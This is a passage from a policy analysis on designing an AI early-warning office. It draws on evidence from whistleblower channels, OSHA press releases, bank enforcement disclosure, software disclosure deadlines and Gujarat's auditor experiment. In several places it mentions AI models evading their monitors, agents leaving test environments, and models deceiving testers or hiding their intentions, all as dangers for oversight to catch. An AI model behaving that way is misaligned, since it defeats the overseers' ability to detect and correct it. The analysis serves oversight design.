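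The reporting route failed because its design let the executive branch decide whether a complaint about its own leader qualified as an urgent concern. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to make that decision. The process got moving again because Atkinson could tell another institution that a complaint was being held up. Staff at an early warning office should be able to do the same for any warning, without permission from anyone in the chain of command.

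The definition would also cause trouble in an AI law, because a laboratory's lawyers could easily describe a safety concern as a difference over policy. The law should instead define an urgent warning by the harm that could follow.

The people involved suffered consequences. Trump and his allies demanded to know who had complained, and some politicians and media outlets circulated a name. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. The law set a deadline for the director but did little to protect the official who enforced it. The head of an AI office would need protection from dismissal without cause, especially if the office had to warn about a project the government supported.

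### Advice and investigation under one roof

The Dutch House for Whistleblowers, which opened in July 2016, advises people who suspect wrongdoing at work. It also investigates the suspected wrongdoing or how the employer treated the person who raised it. The interior ministry funds it but does not direct its cases. It publishes annual figures and anonymised investigation reports, and employers must say how they will respond to its recommendations.

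These jobs conflict because an adviser has to take the worker's side and may tell them not to report at all, while an investigator has to treat the worker and the employer fairly. Members of the Dutch Senate objected to combining them before the House opened, so legislators put the two jobs in separate departments that could not freely share files. A frightened worker might then have to tell the same story twice within the same organisation.

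The House had a poor start. By the end of 2017 it had completed no investigations, and board members resigned amid internal conflict. Maarten Ruys, a former senior civil servant, reviewed it that year, and consultants evaluated it more broadly in 2020. The advice work went better than the investigations, which remained few and slow. Combining advice and investigation was only one cause of the problems, since the organisation was also new, small and badly managed. The Netherlands kept both roles in the House when it passed a new whistleblower law in 2023.

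An AI office could avoid much of this trouble by leaving personal advice to an independent service such as Third Opinion. The office's staff could then concentrate on whether the danger is real. The adviser would also be free to tell someone that the office is the wrong place to go.

### How outsiders can audit a confidential body

Each of these bodies answers to somebody, but few outsiders can check how it handles an individual warning.

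| Body | Who pays | Who can check it | What it publishes | Who must answer a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | The FAA | NASA's inspector general and Congress's auditors | Anonymised reports, monthly totals and studies | Nobody |
| INPO | Member utilities | A board of industry executives, while NRC inspectors may read plant reports | Little about individual plants | The utility, under pressure from other utilities and its insurer |
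| US federal ombuds | The host agency | Outside evaluators, if the agency invites them | Usually trends and totals | Usually nobody |
| Dutch National Ombudsman | The Dutch state | Parliament | Investigation reports and an annual report | Public bodies, which must explain a refusal |
| "Urgent concern" route | Congress, through the inspector general's budget | The intelligence committees | Periodic reports, partly unclassified | The agency head, who must forward a credible complaint within seven days |
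| Dutch House for Whistleblowers | The interior ministry | Evaluators appointed under the law | Anonymised investigation reports and annual figures | The employer, which must respond to recommendations |

The body's own board is the weakest check on it, because board members may share its blind spots. INPO, for example, rates the plants of its own board members. GAO's review was much more useful. GAO worked from the regulator's files, interviewed both sides, and found the unpublished notices whose existence neither side had publicized. But GAO was reviewing the NRC's conduct, so it did not assess whether INPO's ratings were accurate.

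An auditor of an early warning office should read closed cases chosen at random, because an office that picks the cases will offer its successes. The sample can be small. If staff wrongly closed 10% of their cases, a random sample of 20 would include at least one wrongly closed case about 88% of the time. If the office handled only a few dozen cases a year, the auditor could read them all. The auditor would need technical help to recognise a bad decision, and someone other than the office should choose and pay for both the auditor and that help.

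Files will not show warnings that staff never wrote down. To check for these, the auditor could have volunteers send realistic but invented concerns and see how staff handled them. Only the auditor and perhaps the head of the office should know in advance, and the auditor would have to stop the test before anyone warned a laboratory. The auditor could also contact a sample of real sources, with their permission, and ask whether the file matched what they had said.

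According to Homendy's account of the Washington collision, the FAA repeatedly failed to give the NTSB information it had requested, even after agreeing to provide it. Some staff would speak to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. An AI auditor should therefore have a legal right to the files and to private interviews, and should publish a note whenever the office refuses a request.

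### What a count of reports can and cannot show

A rising number of reports can mean that people trust the channel more or that there is more danger to report. The number depends on how many dangerous events occur, how many people notice, and how often they report them. Suppose insiders notice 100 dangers at AI laboratories in one year and report 30% of them. The next year they notice 50 and report 60%. The office receives 30 reports in both years, even though insiders noticed half as many dangers and reported them at twice the rate.

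The number of reports also depends on the amount of activity. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic. The fall is not evidence that pilots became more careful or more afraid to report. An AI office should likewise compare its reports with the number of people and models at work, since laboratories are running many more agents each year.

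Organisations tend to interpret changes in report numbers in the way that suits them. When ASRS was heading for more than 100,000 reports in 2023, NASA called the surge a "positive indication" (AVweb, *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*). That may be right, because airlines encourage reporting and flying had also recovered from the pandemic. But organisations usually explain a fall in reports favourably too. The same ambiguity affects corporate hotlines and surveys of AI staff.

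The Air Charter Safety Foundation received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that the season, better compliance and training might explain the decline, but acknowledged that people might have been reporting fewer of the problems they saw. It noted that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month, so reporting across American aviation had stayed high.

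The best way to tell whether the number of reports reflects trust in the programme or the level of danger is to compare it with records that do not depend on people choosing to report. Investigators could do this in Washington because radar had recorded the aircraft. Helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of airliners an average of 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. One reporting programme for airline pilots received about 18 reports of close calls a year. Even if every report described an encounter within 500 feet, the programme would have captured only about a quarter of these encounters.

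The answer also depends heavily on what counts as close. There were about 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. An AI office would also have to choose a definition when counting how often models evade their monitors, because a loose one would produce thousands of trivial events and a strict one might exclude the next serious incident. The office should choose its definition before it sees the figures and keep it from year to year.

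Reporting can vary widely between groups that face the same danger. Controllers at the airport told investigators that they felt comfortable using their reporting programme, which received 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. Yet an NTSB official said that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner. The Army brigade whose helicopter was in the collision had received no hazard reports of any kind from its pilots in the previous year. The pilots gave no reason, and the NTSB asked the Army to survey them to find out why.

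An early warning office could check employees' reports against laboratories' automatic logs. If the logs showed 40 cases in which an agent had left its test environment, and employees had reported only two of them, the office would know that its reporting channel was failing, even if those two reports had led to excellent repairs. If a laboratory produced no reports, the office should ask to see its logs before assuming that it was safe.

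## Statistical studies of private and public pressure

Automatic logs can show which dangers employees failed to report, but not whether private or public warnings are more likely to get a danger fixed. To learn that, researchers have to compare organisations that came under different kinds of pressure. Private pressure is harder to study because it seldom leaves a record, so a researcher who can count the press releases about a factory can't count the phone calls an inspector made before them.

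Most studies therefore estimate the effect of adding publicity to existing pressure. If publicity helped, the combination worked better than private pressure alone, but publicity might not have worked without the inspections, fines or negotiations that came with it.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence for naming companies comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to send local newspapers and trade publications a press release whenever an inspection led to a large enough fine. The unannounced cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably no more dangerous than one with a $39,000 fine, so if workplaces near the first later behave differently from workplaces near the second, the press release is the likely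 reason.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the fine cutoff for press releases to study workplaces within 5 kilometres of one that OSHA had fined and in the same sector. Later inspections of these neighbours found an average of 2.3 violations when the fine was just below the cutoff, and 0.4 fewer when it was just above. But regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.4 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, or 73%.

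The standard error in Johnson's appendix implies a 95% confidence interval for that figure of about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, so the true reduction could be as small as a fifth. The effect weakened with distance but was still detectable within 50 kilometres, and it lasted into the third year. Johnson also calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), put the number at 40 or more, so the comparison is rough.

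The main way the result could be biased is that OSHA finds violations only where it inspects. If a press release leads the most dangerous workplaces to improve, they have fewer accidents and so fewer inspections, which changes the mix of workplaces in the data. Johnson therefore looked separately at inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Fines fell by about as much in those inspections, though the estimate was less certain. Workplaces near a named one also had fewer serious accidents, which are harder to miss than violations.

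The evidence that naming improves the named workplace itself is weaker. Its violations fell when Johnson counted all later inspections, but when he left out those triggered by complaints, referrals or accidents, the remaining effect could easily have been zero. Most of the measured benefit came from other employers who wanted to avoid being named.

Employers seem to have feared their workers most. OSHA's press releases had a large effect in areas with strong unions and no measurable effect where unions were weak. Customers may matter too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA named it.

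AI laboratories have few unions, but their best researchers have some of the same bargaining power because they can find another job quickly. Naming a laboratory might therefore work if its researchers cared about the danger and had not already accepted it. The benefit to other laboratories is less certain, because an executive who reads that a rival's model deceives its testers may not know how to prevent this in their own model, whereas a factory manager who reads about a missing guardrail knows how to install one.

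OSHA had also inspected and fined the companies before it named them. Johnson's estimate therefore does not cover an early warning office that could name companies but not fine them.

### What changed when bank orders became public

Publicity can also put pressure on the official who issues the warning. Until August 1989, American bank regulators kept most of their formal enforcement orders secret. After a wave of savings-and-loan failures, Congress required them to publish the orders. In *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) compared orders from before and after the change.

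The researchers needed to find unpublished orders, so they worked backwards from termination notices. Regulators had to publish these notices when they ended an old order after 1989, and each one gave the bank's name and the date of the original order. The researchers later added some orders from 1983 and 1984 that they found in the National Archives.

Regulators issued more orders once they had to publish them, and they acted sooner. The faster action is encouraging because slow escalation was the main failure at Silicon Valley Bank. But regulators also relied more on signs of trouble that outsiders could already see. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, which describes an earlier draft of the study, compares a bank at the 75th percentile for bad loans with one at the 25th. The first bank was 1.48 times as likely as the second to receive an order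 before publication was required, and 1.75 times as likely afterwards.

An AI office would be most useful for dangers that outsiders cannot see. If its staff expected the press to judge them, they might spend more time on risks that journalists already knew about, because missing those would be more embarrassing.

The orders got worse as explanations, growing 46% longer, using more standard wording and becoming much harder to read. Regulators still kept the findings behind each order confidential, as the Minneapolis Fed pointed out. The public could see that a regulator had acted, but had little basis for judging whether it had been right.

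Banks under published orders improved their capital and loan quality, but they also lost deposits, especially those above the insurance limit. The losses were larger when newspapers covered the order. Kleymenova and Tomy's 2019 draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, estimates that total deposits fell by between 3.2% and 7%. Banks with published orders also failed nearly nine months earlier than banks with secret ones, according to Chicago Booth. An early failure can be useful because an insolvent bank that stays open may lose even more money, but a bank cannot undo a run by fixing the original problem.

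Regulators might have become stricter after the many failures of the savings-and-loan crisis even if they had not had to publish, but the researchers tested for this and still found an effect. The change was also larger in counties with more newspapers, which a national crisis alone would not easily explain. In those counties, regulators became 40% more likely to issue orders and acted 31% faster.

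Using termination notices to find secret orders creates another problem, because they miss any order that began and ended before August 1989, including those at banks that failed quickly. The secret orders in the data may therefore come disproportionately from banks that survived, which would make the later banks seem to fail faster by comparison. The archive documents help, but they cover only part of the period.

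The count of formal orders also leaves out informal ones. Regulators can still use a confidential memorandum, as the Federal Reserve planned to do at Silicon Valley Bank. An AI office required to publish every "formal" warning would probably issue more informal ones. The requirement to publish should depend on how serious the danger is, whatever staff call the document.

### Governments that improve on paper

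Public criticism has a weaker record with governments, which, unlike banks, have no depositors to lose. In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She measured criticism by Amnesty International, *Newsweek*, *The Economist* and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She looked at each country's human rights record the following year, allowing for its earlier record, wealth, population, wars and level of democracy.

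Political terror, which includes killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, did not decline after criticism. It was slightly higher in countries that Amnesty had criticised more, but moving from the least to the most criticised country raises the next year's predicted score by only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 8. An index of all three kinds of criticism had no significant link with the overall score, but torture and disappearances did increase.

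Political rights, such as fair elections and the freedom to form parties, tended to improve after criticism. This result was not statistically significant in the basic model but was in several others.

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for the difference. A government can pass an election law more easily than it can control every police officer and prison guard. Some rulers also make a visible concession and use violence to cancel its effect, for instance by agreeing to hold an election and then having opposition candidates beaten. A laboratory could similarly respond to criticism by publishing an impressive safety policy while leaving its testing as rushed as before.

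Cause and effect are hard to separate in this study because campaigners criticise governments when they see trouble coming, so violence could rise after criticism without being caused by it. Hafner-Burton tried to solve this by finding factors that predict how much criticism a country attracts but do not directly affect repression. For terror, she used the size of a country's armed forces and how often it missed votes at the UN. Neither predicted criticism very well, and it is hard to believe that the size of an army has nothing to do with repression. She advises particular caution about the terror results. The study is poor evidence that criticism made terror worse, though it is good evidence that criticism did not reliably stop it.

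The average may also understate what criticism can do, because shaming is most common where it is least likely to help. UChicago News describes research showing that leaders are most effective when they shame an ally but mostly shame adversaries, because they have less to lose. openDemocracy's *Shaming and blaming* reports on a later study, which found that criticism by human rights groups can change what governments do, given the right partners and conditions. For a laboratory, the equivalent of an ally might be a major customer or investor, whose criticism would be rarer than a competitor's and much harder to dismiss.

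### Twenty women and a deadlocked bureaucracy

In September 2015 the US government publicised the cases of twenty women it considered political prisoners and called on the governments holding them to release them. In *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, Myrick and Weinstein compared the twenty with women on a longer list that the State Department had considered for the campaign, and with other women imprisoned in the same countries at the same time. The twenty were released at higher rates than either group, and the researchers concluded that the campaign was highly effective.

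The researchers doubted that embarrassment explained the public campaign's apparent success. They interviewed American officials and analysed media coverage, and found little evidence that the campaign had damaged the foreign governments' reputations or mobilised other countries. It seems to have worked mainly by helping officials in Washington who wanted to press for a prisoner's release. Colleagues with other priorities in the country concerned, such as trade or security, had been blocking them. Once the US government had publicly committed itself, these officials could get approval for private negotiations and offer specific inducements.

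An early warning office might face the same obstacle. Suppose its staff tell a government that a laboratory's new model is dangerous. The security agency wants to act, but the defence department wants to use the model and the economics ministry fears losing investment. A public statement could force the government to decide, even if the laboratory did not mind the publicity. A deadline for ministers to reply in writing might also force a decision, without revealing the danger.

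The study's main weakness is how officials chose the twenty women. They may have picked women they already expected to be released, or whose governments wanted something from the United States. Comparing the twenty with the women on the longer list helps, because officials had considered those women too, but the reasons officials chose some women over others could also have affected who was released. Weinstein had also been a senior aide to the American ambassador who led the campaign. That probably gave the researchers better access to officials, but those officials were partly judging their own work.

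The timing of publicity may also matter. Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist, studied Chinese political prisoners whose cases dated from 1994 to 2017. According to The World (2022), he found that international attention helped to free prisoners only when it came early. Governments may find it harder to back down once they have committed to a long sentence. A laboratory may also find it harder to back down once it has announced a model's release date, so an office that keeps extending its private stage could miss the period when publicity would have worked.

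### Software repairs and the threat of disclosure

Software security has the closest existing equivalent to a private warning with a publication trigger. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) and sets a date for publishing the flaw. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has long acted as an intermediary that checks reports of flaws, passes them to vendors and normally publishes them after 45 days.

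In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured how disclosure affected the speed of repairs by comparing how likely a vendor was to release a repair before and after a flaw became public. Their data covered the early 2000s and came from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws.

In the 2006 conference version of the study, Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a repair. Immediate publication of a flaw brought the repair forward by almost 29 days. Vendors repaired severe flaws faster than minor ones and responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The researchers suggest this was because CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors, and vendors valued its analysis. This supports having a competent intermediary under any publication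 rule.

Vendors who received private notices in this study knew that CERT/CC would publish. The 29-day difference is therefore between immediate publication and a private notice that often came with a deadline. A private notice without a deadline might have been much less effective.

People also choose which flaws to publish, and that can distort the comparison. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted the same data and questioned the popular belief that publicity makes vendors work faster. The findings may conflict because researchers keep the most serious flaws private and vendors repair those first. A simple plot would then show faster repairs after private notice, even if publicity speeds up the repair of any given flaw. Arora's team adjusted for severity, which makes their estimate more credible than the plot, but they could adjust only for what their data recorded.

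Publishing a flaw immediately can speed up its repair but still leave users less safe. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to repair a flaw after a private notice, but only 31 days after publication. With publication, every attacker could read about the unrepaired flaw for 31 days, whereas with private notice, attackers would have to find it themselves during the 60 days. Immediate publication is better only if enough attackers already know about the flaw, or if users can protect themselves without the repair.

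### Whether a 90-day deadline survives AI

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the technical details. If a vendor releases a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days.

Vendors usually meet the deadline. Project Zero reported in February 2022 that vendors had fixed 351 (93%) of the 376 flaws it sent them under the 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Project Zero had no comparison group, so the deadline may not have caused the improvement. Many of the flaws were in products made by Apple, Microsoft and Google, which can afford large security teams.

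In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it publishes a short notice about a week after it contacts the vendor. The notice gives the vendor's name, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. If an AI office did the same, the laboratory's name would be public almost from the start, and the private stage would lose some of its benefit.

The deadline depends on the vendor having enough people to meet it, and AI has made that less certain by making flaws much easier to find. Suppose a team can repair 20 serious flaws a month and starts to receive 50. After two months it has 60 waiting, which is three months' work. If the team handles reports in order, every flaw that arrives from then on will miss a 90-day deadline. Even if it abandons the oldest reports, it can repair only 40% of new flaws in time. The team cannot work any faster under the threat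 of publication, so publishing the unrepaired flaws would mainly help attackers.

Volunteers have already felt this pressure. In late 2025 developers of FFmpeg, free software that handles video in many other products, complained publicly that Google was using AI to find flaws in their code and leaving them to write the fixes. Google's defenders replied that the flaws were real and that attackers could find them too. A longer deadline would have given the developers the time they needed, but it would also have left users exposed for longer, because attackers with similar AI tools could find the flaws sooner.

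AI can also write repairs. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to free software projects in six months. If AI raised the team's capacity in the example from 20 repairs a month to 50, the 90-day deadline would work again. Somebody still has to check that each repair works and get users to install it, and those steps may now take longer than writing the code.

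The deadline model therefore still holds when a vendor has spare capacity and chooses not to use it, but not when the vendor is already working as fast as it can. In that case, whoever finds the flaws should report the most dangerous ones first and include a tested fix where possible. The deadline could also vary with how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves.

An AI office could overwhelm a laboratory's safety team in the same way if its automated tests produced hundreds of warnings a week. But unlike FFmpeg's developers, a laboratory that runs a model on its own computers can switch off a feature or restrict access within hours, even if a proper repair takes months. The office could set a short deadline for that temporary protection and a longer one for the repair.

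### Hotlines that stay inside the company

Data on warnings that stay private are rare, but hotline companies have some. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million employee reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells the hotlines, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

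Companies whose employees used the hotline more went on to face fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they did. In the 2018 draft, one standard deviation more hotline use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over three years. A large number of reports may mean that managers hear about problems early enough to deal with them. Stubben and Welch concluded that it does not necessarily mean the company has more problems.

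Good management could explain this result. A company with honest managers may attract more reports and break fewer laws, and installing a hotline at a badly run company might change nothing. Every company in the data had bought a hotline, so the study has no comparison group without one. A drop in lawsuits also does not always mean less harm, because a company that hears early about harassment can either stop it or pay the victim to keep quiet.

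The study is a weak guide to whether AI laboratories would act on the reports they receive. Hotlines deal with matters such as theft, harassment and false accounts. Theft costs the company money directly, and the other two can lead to expensive lawsuits, so managers have good reasons to respond. A dangerous AI model might mostly harm people outside the laboratory, and it might be very profitable until the harm occurred. The hotline results are most relevant to dangers that would also hurt the laboratory.

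### Who can make the change, and who pays for publicity

| Study | What publicity added to | What followed | Could the target make the change? | Who bore the cost of publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Inspections and fines | Far fewer violations at nearby workplaces | Yes, often cheaply | Mainly the named employer |
| Kleymenova and Tomy | Secret enforcement orders | Earlier action by regulators, stronger capital and faster bank failures | Sometimes | The bank, and customers if it failed |
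| Hafner-Burton | Unrecorded diplomacy | No reliable fall in terror, and some gains in political rights | Laws more easily than violence | Rulers, and sometimes their opponents |
| Myrick and Weinstein | Private diplomacy | More releases | Yes, by freeing one person | Mostly the officials who had to act |
| Arora and colleagues | Private notice to vendors, often with a deadline | Faster repairs | Usually | Vendors, and users who had no repair yet |
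| Stubben and Welch | No publicity added | Fewer lawsuits and fines where staff reported more | Usually | Not applicable |

Companies responded to publicity more clearly than governments did, but the demands studied were also easier for companies to meet. OSHA wanted employers to follow known safety rules, while human rights groups wanted rulers to give up violence that helped keep them in power. When the United States made the much smaller request that governments free a particular woman, many agreed. Kelley found a similar pattern in minority laws, where persuasion worked better when domestic opposition was weak. How much the target has to give up seems to explain more than whether it is a company or a state. A laboratory might therefore respond like one of OSHA's factories if an office asks it to repeat a test, but much more like a threatened ruler if asked to abandon its best model.

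Publicity also worked better when the target knew how to fix the problem. Employers could install guardrails, and vendors could rewrite code. A bank that had already made bad loans could only raise new money, which became harder as depositors left. For some AI dangers, such as a model that hides its intentions from testers, no reliable repair may exist. These dangers correspond to the highest repair cost in the worked example, where even guaranteed exposure was too weak to prompt a repair.

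The studies also differ in whom publicity harms. An employer named by OSHA could lose workers or a customer, but the press release did not make its factory more dangerous. Publishing a software flaw puts users at risk until they install a repair. The fair comparison is between the harm publicity does to people other than the target and the harm they would suffer if the target kept delaying. An office could estimate both before each deadline and give its auditor the figures.

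The estimate would be very different once a laboratory had released a model's weights for anyone to download. The laboratory could not recall the copies, so naming it would do little to remove the danger, though it might make rivals more careful. But hospitals, banks and software vendors might still protect themselves if they knew what the model could do. They would need the technical details more than the laboratory's name, and they would need them before most attackers had worked them out.

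## Experiments on backlash, reporting and independence

Experimenters assign treatments at random, so their results do not depend on whom officials chose to name. Nobody can set up enough early warning offices to test confidentiality this way, but researchers have run experiments on whether overseers report honestly, how people react to public criticism, and what makes employees speak up.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audited

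Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to get a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its water and smoke, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. An auditing firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report.

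Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of the plants under the old system. For the rest, they made four changes over two years:

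- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant no longer paid.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

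The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some plants that still paid their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The auditors reported particles in smoke above the legal limit in only 7% of readings, while the engineers found them above it in 59%. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers'.

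Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that were not paying them. The improvement therefore came mainly from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors.

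### Which plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the comparison plants. This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.4, and it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator itself found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on cleaning up,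 even if the regulator knew.

Auditors in the experiment still reported only to the plant and the regulator, with no added publicity, and the worst polluters responded because the regulator could shut them down. This is the best experimental evidence that a private warning can reduce harm when its recipient has the power to act and uses it. It also implies that an early warning office would achieve little by reporting dangers that the regulator tolerates.

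Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, with no clear difference between the two systems, so better auditors did not solve the problem of missing reports either. An AI law would need a penalty for laboratories that refuse an assessment, and officials would have to enforce it.

### What an AI office could copy

Under the White House Accord, each laboratory hires its own auditor, as firms did under Gujarat's old system. A government could instead charge every laboratory a fee and let an independent body choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators could then no longer win business by being lenient, although a laboratory could still offer them a side payment, as in Tirole's model. The fee would have to cover the full cost of testing, or evaluators would cut corners as Gujarat's auditors did.

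Rechecking is easier for AI in one respect, because a second team can run the same test on a saved copy of the same model, while a plant's pollution can change between visits. But AI evaluators do far fewer assessments. An audit team in Gujarat could visit up to 15 plants a year, so with a 20% chance of a recheck at each plant, it had only about a 4% chance of never being rechecked that year. At the same rate, an evaluator who assessed three AI models a year would have about a 50% chance. The office should therefore recheck every important assessment.

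Random assignment of evaluators to laboratories would be harder to copy. The researchers could draw on dozens of auditing firms, but few outside groups can test a frontier model, and some of those groups already work for the laboratories. A new evaluator would also need time to learn a laboratory's systems. Where auditors face this problem, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year.

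Paying for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy, because evaluators have no agreed measure of how deceptive a model is. Evaluators paid for agreeing with a second team might learn to give conventional answers. The office could instead pay them for finding a flaw that engineers had deliberately trained into a copy of a model.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. An office that changed only who hires the evaluators would probably not get the full 80% improvement. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers doing the rechecks might have started to collude with the auditors.

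### Public criticism of a half-kept promise

Gujarat's plants responded to a regulator, but a public warning also has to influence people who have no formal power over a laboratory. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* examines how such people react to criticism. In 2018, Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 American adults to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris climate agreement and promised to cut carbon emissions by 25%. Participants then read that the government had done nothing, cut emissions by 5%, or cut them by the full 25%. Half of them also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed. The table shows how many approved of what the government had done.

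| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Criticism from other countries made a large difference only when the government had partly kept its promise. Most people already disapproved of doing nothing, and most still approved of a kept promise after other countries had criticised it. A 5% cut sounded respectable until critics pointed out how small it was. An AI office might likewise affect public opinion most by publicising a safety commitment that a laboratory had only partly met. The commitment need not be legally binding. In related experiments, Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, found that even a voluntary climate pledge raised support for costly policies to cut emissions.

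However, when the government apologised and said it would do more, criticism of the 5% cut lowered approval by 8 percentage points instead of 22. When it told other countries not to meddle, approval still fell by 16 points. A laboratory's public relations staff would probably also learn that an apology and a promise can limit the loss of approval before the laboratory changes anything. If an office names a laboratory and the laboratory promises to improve, the office should announce a date on which it will report whether the laboratory has done so.

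### Criticism from a rival

American criticism backfired in one study in China. Gruffydd-Jones (2018) surveyed 1,200 Chinese people online in February 2016 for *Citizens and Condemnation*. Some read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China, some read the same criticism from the African Union, and the rest read neither. The American criticism reduced dissatisfaction with women's rights by about 6.6 percentage points and made people less willing to sign a petition for improvements. The African Union's criticism had no measurable effect on dissatisfaction.

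At the end of the survey, Gruffydd-Jones told respondents who had read the criticism that it was aimed at the Chinese government, not the Chinese people. The backlash disappeared, which suggests that people had been defending their country more than its leaders. This is weaker evidence than the random comparison, because the same people had already answered the question.

The American and Chinese results are compatible. The Americans judged an imaginary government that had broken a specific promise, while the Chinese respondents heard a rival power attack their real country in general terms. The critic's identity seemed to matter less to Americans. In a later experiment by Tingley and Tomz, criticism from allies reduced approval about as much as criticism from other countries.

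Both studies also made people read criticism they might normally have skipped. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) tested whether this mattered. He offered 1,163 Chinese internet users a choice of three headlines, one about American criticism of China's response to COVID-19. Just over a third chose that headline. He then randomly assigned each person, regardless of their choice, an article about either the criticism or monster films.

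The criticism had almost no effect on people who had wanted to read about it. Among the others, who were more nationalist on average, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points and with local government by 4.8. Their opinion of how the government had handled COVID-19 did not noticeably change. Although they became more satisfied with government, they also became 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into the subject.

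A laboratory's employees may react like these citizens if they are proud of where they work, and they cannot avoid hearing about a public attack on their employer. An office could reduce the risk of a backlash by criticising a particular decision and the executives who made it, so that other staff do not feel accused. It would also help if the office had no ties to a rival laboratory or a hostile government, but neutrality alone may not be enough, since the African Union's criticism did not persuade anyone either.

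None of these respondents sat on a company's board. Directors know more about the company, and they can lose money or their seats. A drop in public approval might not change their decisions unless it spread to customers, investors or politicians. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientific experts involved in climate negotiations, who were closer to real decisions. Of these, 57% expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect. Their experience gives their view some weight, but the survey recorded their expectations, not what governments did.

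### Rewards, strangers' opinions and the decision to report

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) used an experiment with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to study the decision to report wrongdoing. In their game, a manager and two employees formed a company, and six other people played the public. The manager could raise the company's earnings by "breaking the law", which took the equivalent of a dollar from each member of the public. The employees shared the gain. Before learning what the manager had done, each employee had to say whether they would report law-breaking. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

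The researchers offered some employees a $5 reward for reporting. They told some employees that members of the public could send a smiling or frowning face to anyone who reported. They also varied whether the public knew that the manager's law-breaking had cost them money.

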